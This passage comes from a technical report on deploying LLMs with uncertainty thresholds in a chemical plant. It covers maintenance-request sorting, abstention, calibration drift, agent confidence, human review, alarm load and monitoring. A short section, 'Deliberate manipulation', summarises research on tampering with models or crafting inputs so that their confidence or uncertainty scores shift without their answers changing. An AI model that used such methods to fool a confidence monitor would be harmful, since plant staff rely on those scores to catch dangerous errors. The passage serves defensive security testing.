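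*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) turns this example into a short proof. The same command is given in two machine states, and the right answer is "allow" in the first and "deny" in the second. A model that sees only the command receives the same input both times. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is right in one state and wrong in the other. If it allows the command with probability q, its expected number of right answers is q in the first state and 1 − q in the second, which also totals one out of two. The same limit applies to a larger or better-trained model.

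An uncertainty signal calculated from the command and the model can't distinguish the two states either, so it gives the right answer and the wrong answer the same score. On a set of such pairs, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as a random signal's. At best, it scores both cases as doubtful, so the system defers both.

Taukoor and colleagues then tested four small open-weight models on 15 such pairs, from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of the pairs, the two states differed in a single value, such as the tank level or a door lock. The models first saw the command alone, then with the safety rules, and finally with both the rules and the machine state. Each model answered every case five times, and its most frequent answer counted. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right in both states. The last two columns cover all 50 cases in the experiment, including the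 pairs.

| Model | Pairs right, command only | Pairs right, with rules | Pairs right, with rules and state | Cases right, command only | Cases right, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 | 17 of 50 | 28 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 13 | 33 of 50 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 29 of 50 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 | 11 | 18 of 50 | 43 |

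Without machine state, models got a few pairs right only by chance, since the two prompts in each pair were identical and repeated runs gave different answers. When the two states in each pair were swapped, the three models that had used the state mostly reversed their answers to match. Llama still denied nearly everything, regardless of the state.

Ordinary accuracy would have misled an assessor here. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied every command and Mistral 7B allowed every command. Because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe, Mistral Small got 33 right and Mistral 7B got 17, which made Mistral Small look almost twice as good. If 33 of the cases had been safe instead, the ranking would have been reversed.

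Given the command alone, both Mistral models gave the same verdict in all five repeats on all 50 cases. A signal based on agreement would have rated all of those verdicts as certain, including Mistral 7B's approval of 33 unsafe commands. Taukoor and colleagues did not test uncertainty signals, so this is an inference from their data. They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which suppresses variation, and a higher setting might have produced more disagreement. The weakest models still made unanimous errors when they were also given the state. Mistral 7B was then unanimous on 49 cases and right on 28, so it was unanimously wrong on at least 21.

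The experiment is small. The researchers wrote the commands, chose the states and made up all the rules except the filling station's, which come from a real controller. The state values were complete and current, which plant data often isn't. Stronger models would probably use the state better. None of this affects the proof, which applies to any model that has to answer without the state.

### Letting the model say what it lacks

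One objection is that the test forced the models to choose. The proof doesn't rule out that a model allowed to defer might answer that it needs to know whether the light curtain is clear, and Taukoor and colleagues agree that a real interface should offer this option. Some of the models' replies mentioned missing values, but some of those then assumed them. Given the rules but no state, Qwen gave no clear verdict on 37 of the 50 cases, apparently because of the limit on reply length rather than caution. When the researchers allowed longer replies, it gave a verdict on every case.

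Other studies have given models the option to defer, and the models often did not take it. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to each of 500 medical multiple-choice questions with "insufficient information". GPT-4o chose that option for 38 percent of questions, GPT-5 for 19 percent and a small Llama model for 16 percent. The test is a little unfair, since the questions were still complete and only the right option was missing. GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69, so this signal moved in the right direction even though the model usually did not choose "insufficient information".

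Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, studied a problem closer to the plant's. Some of their questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if so. All the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, abstained less reliably than people did. They often identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on. Extra training that rewarded small models for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7 percent on average, so training can at least partly correct the weakness. Ordinary reasoning training seems to make it worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that *AbstentionBench* (2025) found such training degraded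 abstention by 24 percent on average.

A model can also defer unnecessarily. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option made models decline many questions that they answered correctly without it. An assessor should therefore test each command with a state that permits it, a state that forbids it, and the state missing. The model passes only if it allows the first, denies the second and defers the third. Where the required values can be specified in advance, ordinary software can check that they are present before the LLM sees the command, which is more dependable than relying on the model to detect missing values.

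The maintenance sorter has the same weakness. "Flange dripping on line 12" is urgent if the line is full of solvent under pressure, and routine if operators have already drained and isolated it. The LLM reads the request and perhaps the equipment register, but neither records whether the line is in use today. To find such cases, the assessor can ask planners what they look up before they decide, and check whether the LLM receives it. For each missing item, the assessor writes two cases with the same request but opposite correct labels. If planners confirm that such pairs occur in practice, the plant has to supply the missing item or send those requests to a planner. A stricter uncertainty threshold can't separate the two cases, because the LLM receives the same input in both.

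The plant's error count can also omit these errors. A planner who relabels an old request from its text alone lacks the same fact as the LLM, so both may choose the same wrong label. The upper bound on the miss rate is valid only if the labels treated as correct reflect what the fitter found, so the assessor should check a sample of them against the completed work orders.

### Checking advice against a plant description

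A model that has all the facts can still recommend the wrong action. For example, it may correctly identify that a reactor has lost cooling, then propose a step that skips part of the procedure or relies on a flow meter known to be faulty. A test that scores only the diagnosis would mark this response correct.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, offer a way to test the action itself. The LLM's advice goes into a structured record that states the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence used and the model's confidence. Software then compares the record with a plant profile, a version-controlled description of the equipment, procedures and safety limits. The action has to pass five checks:

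1. The record is complete and refers to things that exist in the profile.
2. The evidence is valid, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The advice addresses the hazard that matters for the decision, or passes the decision to someone else.
4. The procedures and the system's level of authority permit the action.
5. A simulation or a set of rules predicts acceptable physical consequences over a fixed period.

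An action that fails any check gets no score, so neither a persuasive explanation nor the model's confidence can make up for a broken safety limit. The checks use fixed rules instead of a second LLM, so the same record always gets the same verdict. Advice to verify a reading, hold the current state or escalate to a person counts as a valid action. In one distillation-column case, escalation is required because the system has no authority to act directly.

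An assessor can find confident errors by listing the actions that failed a check, from highest to lowest model confidence. A confidence threshold would let through the actions at the top of the list. The check that failed also indicates the cause, which matters because stale evidence needs a different remedy from an action outside the model's authority.

ADMITBench is so far only a framework. Its first release contains two profiles, one for a stirred reactor and one for a distillation column, both from the same project. It includes no results for any model. The verdicts also depend on the quality of the profile. If the profile contains an outdated procedure, the software will approve advice that follows it. Writing a reliable profile for a whole plant would be a large engineering job, though much of the material should already exist in the plant's hazard studies and operating procedures.

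### Errors learned in training

An LLM can also be consistently wrong even when it has all the information it needs. Suppose it has learned from general text that "weeping" describes a trivial leak. It will label a weeping solvent joint as routine in every sample, because all the samples come from the same model.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well uncertainty signals find such errors. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same wrong meaning. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four small and medium-sized open-weight models and two sets of general-knowledge and science questions.

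| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's failure on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from its definition, since answers with one shared meaning have an entropy of zero. The other rows are more informative because token probability and P(True) also lost much of their power to detect errors, even though they don't depend on comparing samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than small models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. If that pattern holds for current models, uncertainty signals will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as LLMs improve.

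Models can be confidently wrong even when they are able to answer a question correctly. *HACK* (2025) found that 9 to 43 percent of models' wrong answers to such questions came with high certainty.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models were wrong less often, but their wrong answers were more alike. On questions with ten options, the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers matched rose from 59 to 77 percent. This measure means little for the sorter, which has only one wrong label to choose, but it matters more for an assistant that recommends a tightening torque, because a repeated wrong figure looks well established. In the smaller model, a high answer probability went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was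 on. A plant that switches on reasoning to improve accuracy therefore has to test its uncertainty signal again.

The threshold test from the plant's calibration set counts these errors if the planners' labels are right. A phrase that causes the LLM to give a wrong label in every sample adds to the number of wrong labels accepted, which raises the upper bound. But the bound is an average, so it doesn't identify the phrase. The assessor should collect every wrong label that passed the threshold, look for shared wording or equipment, and write twenty or thirty new requests around each suspect phrase. If the LLM mislabels most of them with low uncertainty, a simple rule can send requests containing that phrase to a planner.

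A second LLM can catch some of these errors, because different models tend to have different blind spots. Tan and colleagues report that a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Adding a classifier on a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same errors more often when they are accurate or come from the same developer.

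The plant can calculate how much the two LLMs' misses can overlap. Suppose the sorter misses 25 of 500 urgent requests a year, and a planner reads any request that either LLM labels urgent. If the second LLM misses 10 percent of those 25, both miss two or three urgent requests a year, which is within the 1 percent limit. If it misses half of them, both miss about 12, or 2.4 percent. The plant can find out which figure is closer only by testing on its own requests.

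### Changes after calibration

The guarantees behind a threshold depend on future requests coming from the same population as the calibration requests. Plants change constantly, and uncertainty signals detect some changes more easily than others.

Uncertainty signals do not reveal a change in equipment if the LLM receives the same text as before. If a plant converts pump P-204B from water to solvent and nobody updates the register, "Seal dripping on P-204B" goes from routine to urgent, but the LLM reports the same confidence. Similarly, an assistant that answers from an outdated manual can be confident in a wrong answer because the answer matches the manual. Requests from a new production unit are less dangerous because they may raise the LLM's uncertainty. The system then defers more of them, which is inconvenient but safe.

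A shift in the proportion of urgent requests changes the error rate at a given score, even if the requests look the same. If 5 percent of requests are urgent and 1 in 200 routine labels with a particular score is wrong, an increase in the urgent share to 10 percent raises the error rate at that score to about 1 in 95. The plant's separate limit on missed urgent requests still holds after such a shift.

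Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how far thresholds miss their targets when the data change. They set thresholds for 19 signals to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share actually caught on trivia questions. With Llama-3-8B, thresholds for P(True) missed their targets by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the calibration questions were also trivia, 8.7 points when they came from another set of factual questions, and 25.5 points when they were school mathematics problems. Thresholds for semantic entropy missed by 3.5, 6.5 and 7.3 points in the same three cases. Few plants will see a change as large as the one from mathematics to trivia, but a new unit could bring a change like the one between the two sets of factual questions.

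Recalibrating the confidence figures beforehand doesn't necessarily protect against this. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one correction based on token probabilities worked well on data similar to what it was fitted on, but was worse than no correction when applied to a different area of mathematics.

An assessor can simulate such changes with old records. They can set the threshold on requests from all units but one, count the misses on the remaining unit, and repeat this for each unit. They can also calibrate on last year's requests and test on this year's. Neither test is enough for the converted pump, so the assessor should also edit the register entry for some equipment in a test copy and check that the labels change when they should. If they don't, the LLM is not using the register; otherwise, the remaining risk is that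 staff update it too slowly.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) proposes keeping a second threshold in reserve. Developers choose one threshold by testing on ordinary data and another by testing on data that imitate a shift. The system applies the stricter one to unfamiliar inputs and, after an alarm, to all inputs, so detecting a shift can make the system more cautious but never less. The method depends on a working alarm, which operational monitoring must provide, and on imitation data that resemble the real change. It would not help with the converted pump, because its requests look entirely familiar.

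### Deliberate manipulation

Anyone who can influence a model's training or input may be able to change its confidence independently of its answer. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) showed that tampering with a model can greatly increase its uncertainty on chosen inputs without changing its answers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that manipulated input can shift a model's stated confidence whether or not the answer changes.

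Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors barely affected most of the uncertainty signals they tested, but prompts written to induce overconfidence made many of the signals worse at detecting the model's errors. Signals based on agreement among samples were more robust than those based on token probabilities.

*Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) reports that wrong answers caused by manipulated input tended to carry higher uncertainty, which could help detect the attack. However, that manipulation targeted the answers, and an attacker who knows about the uncertainty threshold has a reason to target the signal as well.

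At the plant, false confidence would let a wrong label through, while false doubt would send planners hundreds of requests that need no review and bury the urgent ones. Security testers should therefore work on an isolated copy of the system, record the label and the score separately, and report every case in which the score crosses the threshold but the label stays the same. Even if they find no such cases, the security argument cannot rely on the signal and still depends on restricting what the LLM reads and can change.

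### Agents that act over many steps

The errors so far each concern a single output. An agent makes a series of decisions, and one bad decision can spoil the whole task. If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, all of them succeed in about 82 percent of tasks (0.99²⁰). Nearly one task in five then contains an error, although each step looks safe on its own.

The steps in an agent's task are rarely independent, so multiplying their confidence values can overestimate or underestimate the chance that the whole task succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* illustrates this with an agent whose two steps both depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives a 25 percent chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50 percent if both steps need heads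 and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. Good calibration at every step therefore doesn't establish the reliability of the whole task.

The same paper measured what happens in practice, mainly in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to do a chore. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and in the success of the whole task. A step counted as an error if it took the agent further from its goal, as measured by a planning program that had the best route.

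| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Confidence in the action at the first error | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Tasks with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |
| AUROC of the agent's forecast of success | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of a forecast from the step number alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

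The agents usually made their first error early and were confident when they made it. In about six out of ten of those tasks, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error but had too few steps left to finish. Counting steps predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts did, since tasks that run long are usually failing. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, so a monitor that relied on them would have stopped the wrong tasks.

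Forecasts also became too optimistic towards the end. Over the last ten possible steps, the stated chance of success exceeded the actual rate by 42 percentage points for Qwen and 83 for Llama. Qwen's early forecasts were too pessimistic, so averaging over all steps partly hid both errors. Overconfidence also grew in a question-answering task with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. It was 25 points early in the task and 61 points late, although the late figure rests on only 13 observations. An assessor should ask for results at each stage of a task, and for a comparison with the step count.

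Recalibration did not make the forecasts useful. For Llama, it reduced the calibration error to almost zero, but only by making every forecast nearly the same, so the monitor had no information about which tasks would fail.

In ALFWorld, a household simulation, multiplying the success rates of single steps gave predictions that were too pessimistic. For Qwen, the predicted share of tasks that would get through 20 steps without an error was 49 percent, but the actual share was 62 percent because errors tended to cluster in the same tasks. These exact figures are a poor guide to those for a maintenance agent, but clustering seems likely there as well. If an agent that reads vibration reports picks the wrong pump at the start, it can then close the work order and postpone the inspection without making another mistake, and with high confidence at each step.

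*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a confidence score for the whole run on signals from all its steps. This avoids multiplying the confidence scores of individual steps, but it requires complete runs with known outcomes for training.

The plant needs to run whole tasks for its acceptance test anyway. If a task has 20 independent steps, keeping task failures below 1 percent means that each step may fail only about 0.05 percent of the time. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 5,960 steps without an error. Completing 299 whole tasks without a failure takes about the same number of steps and supports the same claim, but the assessor does not have to assume that the steps are independent or judge each one. The assessor should run these tasks in a copy of the planning system and compare the final records with the correct ones. In some additional runs, the assessor should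 deliberately give the agent a wrong pump number near the start to see whether its confidence ever falls.

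## Human review, fallback and monitoring

Holding back a doubtful output reduces risk only if something better replaces it. That can be a decision by a person with the time, information and authority to make it, or a fallback that works without the LLM. For example, a planner who receives the deferred request "Flange dripping on line 12" must be able to find out what the line contains before the leak gets worse, and to send a fitter without waiting for a manager's approval.

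### Errors that remain after review

At the strict threshold, the LLM handles 5,000 of the plant's 10,000 yearly requests alone and gets 20 wrong. The other 5,000, about 14 a day, go to planners, and the LLM's labels for 580 of them are wrong. If planners fail to correct 20 percent of those, 116 wrong labels pass review. The whole process then produces 136 wrong labels, an error rate of 1.36 percent, although the labels accepted without review met their 1 percent target.

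A stricter threshold can't bring the total under 1 percent, because planners would leave 120 of the 600 errors (20 percent) uncorrected even if they reviewed every request. To get below 1 percent, the plant needs reviewing that catches more errors or an LLM that makes fewer.

| Arrangement | Wrong labels accepted unread | Wrong labels that pass review | Error rate of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
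| Strict threshold, planners miss 20% | 20 | 116 | 1.36% |
| Planners review everything, miss 20% | 0 | 120 | 1.20% |
| Planners miss 10% | 20 | 58 | 0.78% |
| A second planner catches half of what the first missed | 20 | 58 | 0.78% |
| A better LLM makes 380 errors in the deferred half | 20 | 76 | 0.96% |

With the current LLM, planners may miss at most 79 of the 580 errors, or 13.6 percent. A second planner would have to reread the requests where the first planner kept the LLM's label, about 12 a day. The table assumes that the second planner catches only half of the remaining errors, because a request that misleads one planner will often mislead another.

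These figures also assume that planners never change a right label to a wrong one. In full, the yearly number of errors is

20 + 580m + 4,420s

where m is the share of wrong labels that planners fail to correct and s is the share of right labels that they spoil. If s is only 2 percent, it adds 88 errors, and the error rate rises from 1.36 to 2.24 percent. Most of these would be routine requests marked urgent.

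Missed urgent requests are more serious, and review does little to reduce them here. Of the 25 urgent requests that the LLM would label routine in a year, 15 pass the strict threshold, so no planner sees them. Even if planners made no mistakes, the plant would still miss 3 percent of its 500 urgent requests. Suppose a simple rule sent every request that mentions a leak, a smell or rising pressure to a planner, and caught 12 of the 15. Planners would then see 22 of the 25. The other three would still be missed, so planners could miss at most two of the 22 if the whole process is to miss no more than 1 percent, or five requests.

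*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers alarms that rely on an operator to help prevent a major accident. If a company claims that the alarm and the operator together reduce the risk by a factor of more than 10, HSE treats them as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet much stricter standards. The sorter is not such an alarm, but the threshold is a useful reference point for how much credit to give its reviewers. Planners who catch 80 percent of errors reduce them by a factor of 5. A claim that they catch 95 percent would mean a factor of 20, twice the level above which HSE applies the stricter standards to alarms.

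### How often people correct an AI system

Measured rates vary too much for a plant to rely on one from another experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a quality score from an AI system, and half also saw a heatmap highlighting the part that looked abnormal. In a parallel experiment, 113 radiologists received the same two kinds of help with chest X-rays.

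| Group | Wrong AI assessments left uncorrected | Right AI assessments overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists, score only | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 49.2% | 17.9% |

The two columns correspond to m and s. The sorter's process would make about 386 errors a year, mostly spoiled labels, at the rates of the factory workers who saw only a score. It would make about 100 at the heatmap group's rates, which is right at the 1 percent limit. However, the first column for factory workers is based on very few cases, because the AI system was wrong on only about five of the 200 pictures.

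Workers who saw only a score found 82 percent of the defects, while the AI system alone found 92.9 percent. Adding an experienced worker therefore made detection worse unless the worker could also see what the score was based on.

### Whether reviewers see the model's answer first

Showing a planner the LLM's doubtful label saves a little time but can bias the planner towards it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people looked for animals in 80 wildlife photographs on which an AI system had deferred. The system's answer was right for half of them. People were right 58.4 percent of the time when they knew nothing about the system, and 61.9 percent when they knew only that it had deferred. On the photographs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer without the deferral notice reduced accuracy to 41.9 percent, worse than guessing.

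People also tended to fail on the same photographs as the AI system. When they could not see its answer, they were right on 66.3 percent of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5 percent of those it had not. The plant should expect a similar pattern, since a vague request is hard for planners as well as the model. It therefore has to measure its planners' error rate on deferred requests, because their error rate on ordinary requests will be an underestimate.

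Telling people that the system deferred can also have drawbacks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 hospital clinicians on patients with acute breathing failure. An AI system estimated the likelihood of three possible causes, and the clinicians chose treatments. For some clinicians, the system replaced its wrong estimates with the message "the model defers to you" and still showed most of the right ones.

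| On conditions the AI system got wrong | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong estimate shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| System deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although each had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this. The test was close to a best case for deferral, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong estimate. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians new to such tools and by 2 points among those who had used them before, though the two groups also differed in age and profession.

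The sorter defers a whole request, as in the wildlife experiment, so the planner sees no other estimates that could distract from the missing one. But a planner could still take "deferred" to mean "nothing obviously urgent here". The plant can reduce both problems by hiding the LLM's label, stating that the request needs a decision, and making the planner choose a label instead of approving one.

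The software can then compare the two labels and send any disagreement to a second planner. If the first planner misses 20 percent of the LLM's errors and mislabels 2 percent of the requests the LLM labels correctly, there will be about 550 disagreements a year, or three every two days. This arrangement catches the first planner's mistakes on requests the LLM labels correctly, but none of the 116 LLM errors that pass review, because with only two possible labels, the planner and the LLM choose the same label when both are wrong.

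### Displaying confidence

Few studies have examined how an AI system should communicate its confidence. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three, with an average of 151 participants.

More detailed uncertainty displays have not made people more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an LLM's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each uncertain word. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in all four groups, with no significant difference.

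The displays did change how people used the answers. Compared with the group that saw no uncertainty information, those who saw shaded words agreed with the LLM more often (73 percent of the time versus 67 percent). Those who saw a score for each step opened the supplied links less often (on 32 percent of questions versus 56 percent) and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the participants worked in medicine, and the confidence LLMs report tends to be too high, so experts with a better signal might do better.

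Highlighting helped the factory workers but not the people who saw shaded words, probably because it marked different things. The heatmap pointed to a place on the circuit board that the worker could inspect, while the shading marked words in the LLM's answer, which readers can't check just by looking at them. The sorter's equivalent of the heatmap would highlight words in the request that might indicate danger, such as "dripping". Nobody has tested this on maintenance requests, and it could distract planners from the unmarked words.

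A plain confidence figure may help more when people are busy. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing this figure did not improve accuracy, decision time or workload for people managing uncrewed vehicles. Some earlier experiments did find a benefit from graded warnings, and their participants were also doing a second task.

People can also learn how far to trust a system's stated confidence. In the experiments in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants learned through repeated experience to correct for misleading confidence signals. The paper's model of this process updates trust after each case, so the learning depends on finding out which answer was right. A planner rarely hears what the fitter found at line 12. If the plant displays confidence figures, it should send the fitter's findings back to the planner who made the decision.

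### How many flags a person can handle

Process plants have long experience of overloading people with warnings. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts that Esso investigators once counted 8,500 alarms in a single 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute. Industry guidance now sets benchmarks for each operator, which IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects from two alarm standards and a guide by the equipment users' association EEMUA:

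- about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, with more than two rated as poor
- no more than ten alarms in the busiest ten minutes
- less than 1 percent of the time in an alarm flood, which starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five

The first benchmark reflects the time an operator needs to assess an alarm, act and see the plant respond. Honeywell (2005) cites two modelling studies that found the limit of ten after an upset reasonable, given the limits of human attention. EEMUA's guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

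Fourteen reviews a day is a small number compared with 144 alarms, the daily total at one every ten minutes. A planner in an office can do them easily, but for a night operator working between alarms, they add to the alarm load. Reviews also bunch together. If a site restart produces 150 requests in a day, about 75 will need review, when planners are busiest.

Flagging uncertain advice for human review is harder when an LLM advises operators during alarms, because the flags arrive while the operators are handling the alarms. If ten alarms sound in ten minutes and the LLM adds a comment flagged as uncertain to five of them, the operator has 15 items to deal with. During a process upset, the software should leave out uncertain advice and let the operator follow the written procedure.

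A control-room experiment shows how AI advice can stop helping under this kind of load. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI tool that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. In two simpler faults, that group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same screens but no tool. In a third scenario, with an alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not control the plant significantly better. In a separate comparison, filtering out unimportant alarms reduced failures during the flood. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the AI tool. Still, to help operators in an upset, a plant should probably improve its alarm system before it adds an LLM.

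### When nobody responds

A deferred request needs a deadline and a default action if nobody answers in time. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises that operators should have time to respond before the plant's condition gets worse, so the deadline should depend on the hazard, not on office hours. Suppose the chemical plant decides that no possible leak should wait more than four hours for a decision. If no planner has answered by then, the software moves the request to the urgent queue. Leaving it in the routine queue would treat every unanswered request as one that can wait.

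The safe default creates a lot of unnecessary urgent work if the plant uses it often. Over a weekend without a planner, it would mark about 27 deferred requests as urgent, although only one of them would be. The plant therefore needs a named person on every shift, such as the shift supervisor, to review deferred requests, and should use the default only when that person is unavailable.

For other uses of LLMs, things should usually stay as they were if nobody responds. If nobody approves an agent's proposal to postpone a bearing inspection, the inspection stays on its original date. If an operator doesn't respond to the LLM's advice about an alarm, the alarm and the automatic shutdown still work. An LLM that sets a cooling-water valve is different, because the valve has to be in some position. A conventional controller must take over within the time the reactor allows, without waiting for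 a person.

### Returning to non-AI operation

A fallback must work entirely without the LLM. An outage that stops the LLM can also stop a retry with the same supplier or a second LLM on the same server. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes a design for autonomous systems that follows this principle, but reports no experiment. In this design, an LLM helps safety-monitoring software predict violations. If the predictions are unreliable, the software discards them and continues as an ordinary monitor.

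The sorter's fallback is a planner who reads all 27 requests a day. This doubles the usual number of reviews, so the plant has to know in advance who would do the extra work. The plant should switch the LLM off for a day every month or two to test the fallback and keep planners in practice with easy requests as well as doubtful ones.

The international guidance on AI in operational technology leaves the thresholds for this switch to the plant, which might return to manual sorting as soon as any of these happens:

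- the LLM or its uncertainty score is unavailable for an hour
- the supplier's version number changes without notice
- more than 20 deferred requests are waiting for a decision
- a request about a dangerous fault turns up among the accepted routine labels

The switch to the fallback should be automatic, but the return should be manual and happen only after a named person has found the cause. For a limit on a rate or a backlog, the level for returning should be well below the level that triggers the switch, as in the definition of an alarm flood. Otherwise the plant may flip between the two modes several times a day.

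### Monitoring the system in use

A plant needs several kinds of monitoring, because each is blind to some failures.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests deferred | Unfamiliar requests; a changed signal; a growing workload | Confident errors |
| Random audit of accepted labels | Common errors, including confident ones | Rare errors; facts missing from the text |
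| Fitter's verdict on each completed job | Errors that are visible only on site | Harm before the visit; faults that the fitter doesn't record |
| Test requests in the review queue | Careless or overloaded reviewers | Anything in the accepted stream |
| Statistics on incoming text | New equipment, vocabulary or ways of writing | Changes on site that don't alter the text |
| Complete logs | The cause of a known error | Errors that nobody has noticed |
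| Fixed test set | A changed model or prompt | Problems that the test set doesn't contain |

The share of requests deferred is the easiest measure to track. The sorter should defer about half of the roughly 192 requests it receives each week, though chance alone will move the weekly share between roughly 43 and 57 percent. A rise usually means that planners need help. A fall can mean either that the system has improved or that the LLM has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

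Random audits find rare errors slowly. Each year the plant accepts about 4,700 routine labels without anyone checking them, and 15 of them are on urgent requests. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these errors, planners would have to check about 850 labels at random, or 16 a week. Sorting the results by production unit makes an audit more useful. The risk-rating tool described in Pharmaceutical Online passed every individual review, and only a comparison of sites exposed its fault.

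Fitters can check far more labels with almost no extra work, because one eventually visits every routine job. They could tick a box on the work order if the job should have been urgent. This would reveal changes that weren't in the request, such as a pump that now handles solvent. The answer may come a week late, so it would be more useful for preventing later errors than for correcting the current one.

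To measure how often its planners miss errors, the plant can add two invented requests a week to the review queue and withdraw them before anyone sends a fitter. That gives about 100 tests a year. If planners missed 20 of them, the true miss rate would probably be between 13 and 29 percent. This estimate is too imprecise to show that planners meet the 13.6 percent limit, but the tests would reveal a serious decline.

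### Reconstructing a decision

If a leak injures someone, investigators will need to know what the LLM received, what it returned and what people did next. Running the request again may give a different answer, so the log has to contain the original output, along with:

- the request and the equipment entry that the LLM received
- the versions of the model, prompt and software
- the label, the uncertainty score and the threshold in force
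- who reviewed the request, what they saw on the screen, when they decided and what they chose
- what the fitter found

EU law requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for six months, which may be too short for a slow fault such as corrosion. The plant could keep each log entry for as long as it keeps the related work order.

### When the supplier changes the model

When the supplier replaces the model, the old threshold is no longer valid, and the supplier may not announce the change. To detect it, the plant can send the same 50 past requests every night and compare the labels and scores with their normal variation. A clear shift shows that something has changed, but not whether the results are better.

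For an announced change, the plant can run both models for a month while still using the old one's answers. If the models disagree on 4 percent of about 830 requests, planners have only 33 to examine. Examining these shows where the new model is better or worse, but doesn't reveal errors that both models make. The new model still has to pass the original acceptance test with its own threshold.

That test needs at least a year of urgent requests, so the plant should keep an archive of them with verified labels. The plant also has to add recent requests and remove outdated ones, or the new model will be tested on requests about equipment the plant no longer has. If the supplier withdraws the old model before the new one has passed, planners go back to sorting every request by hand.

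## Making and judging the safety case

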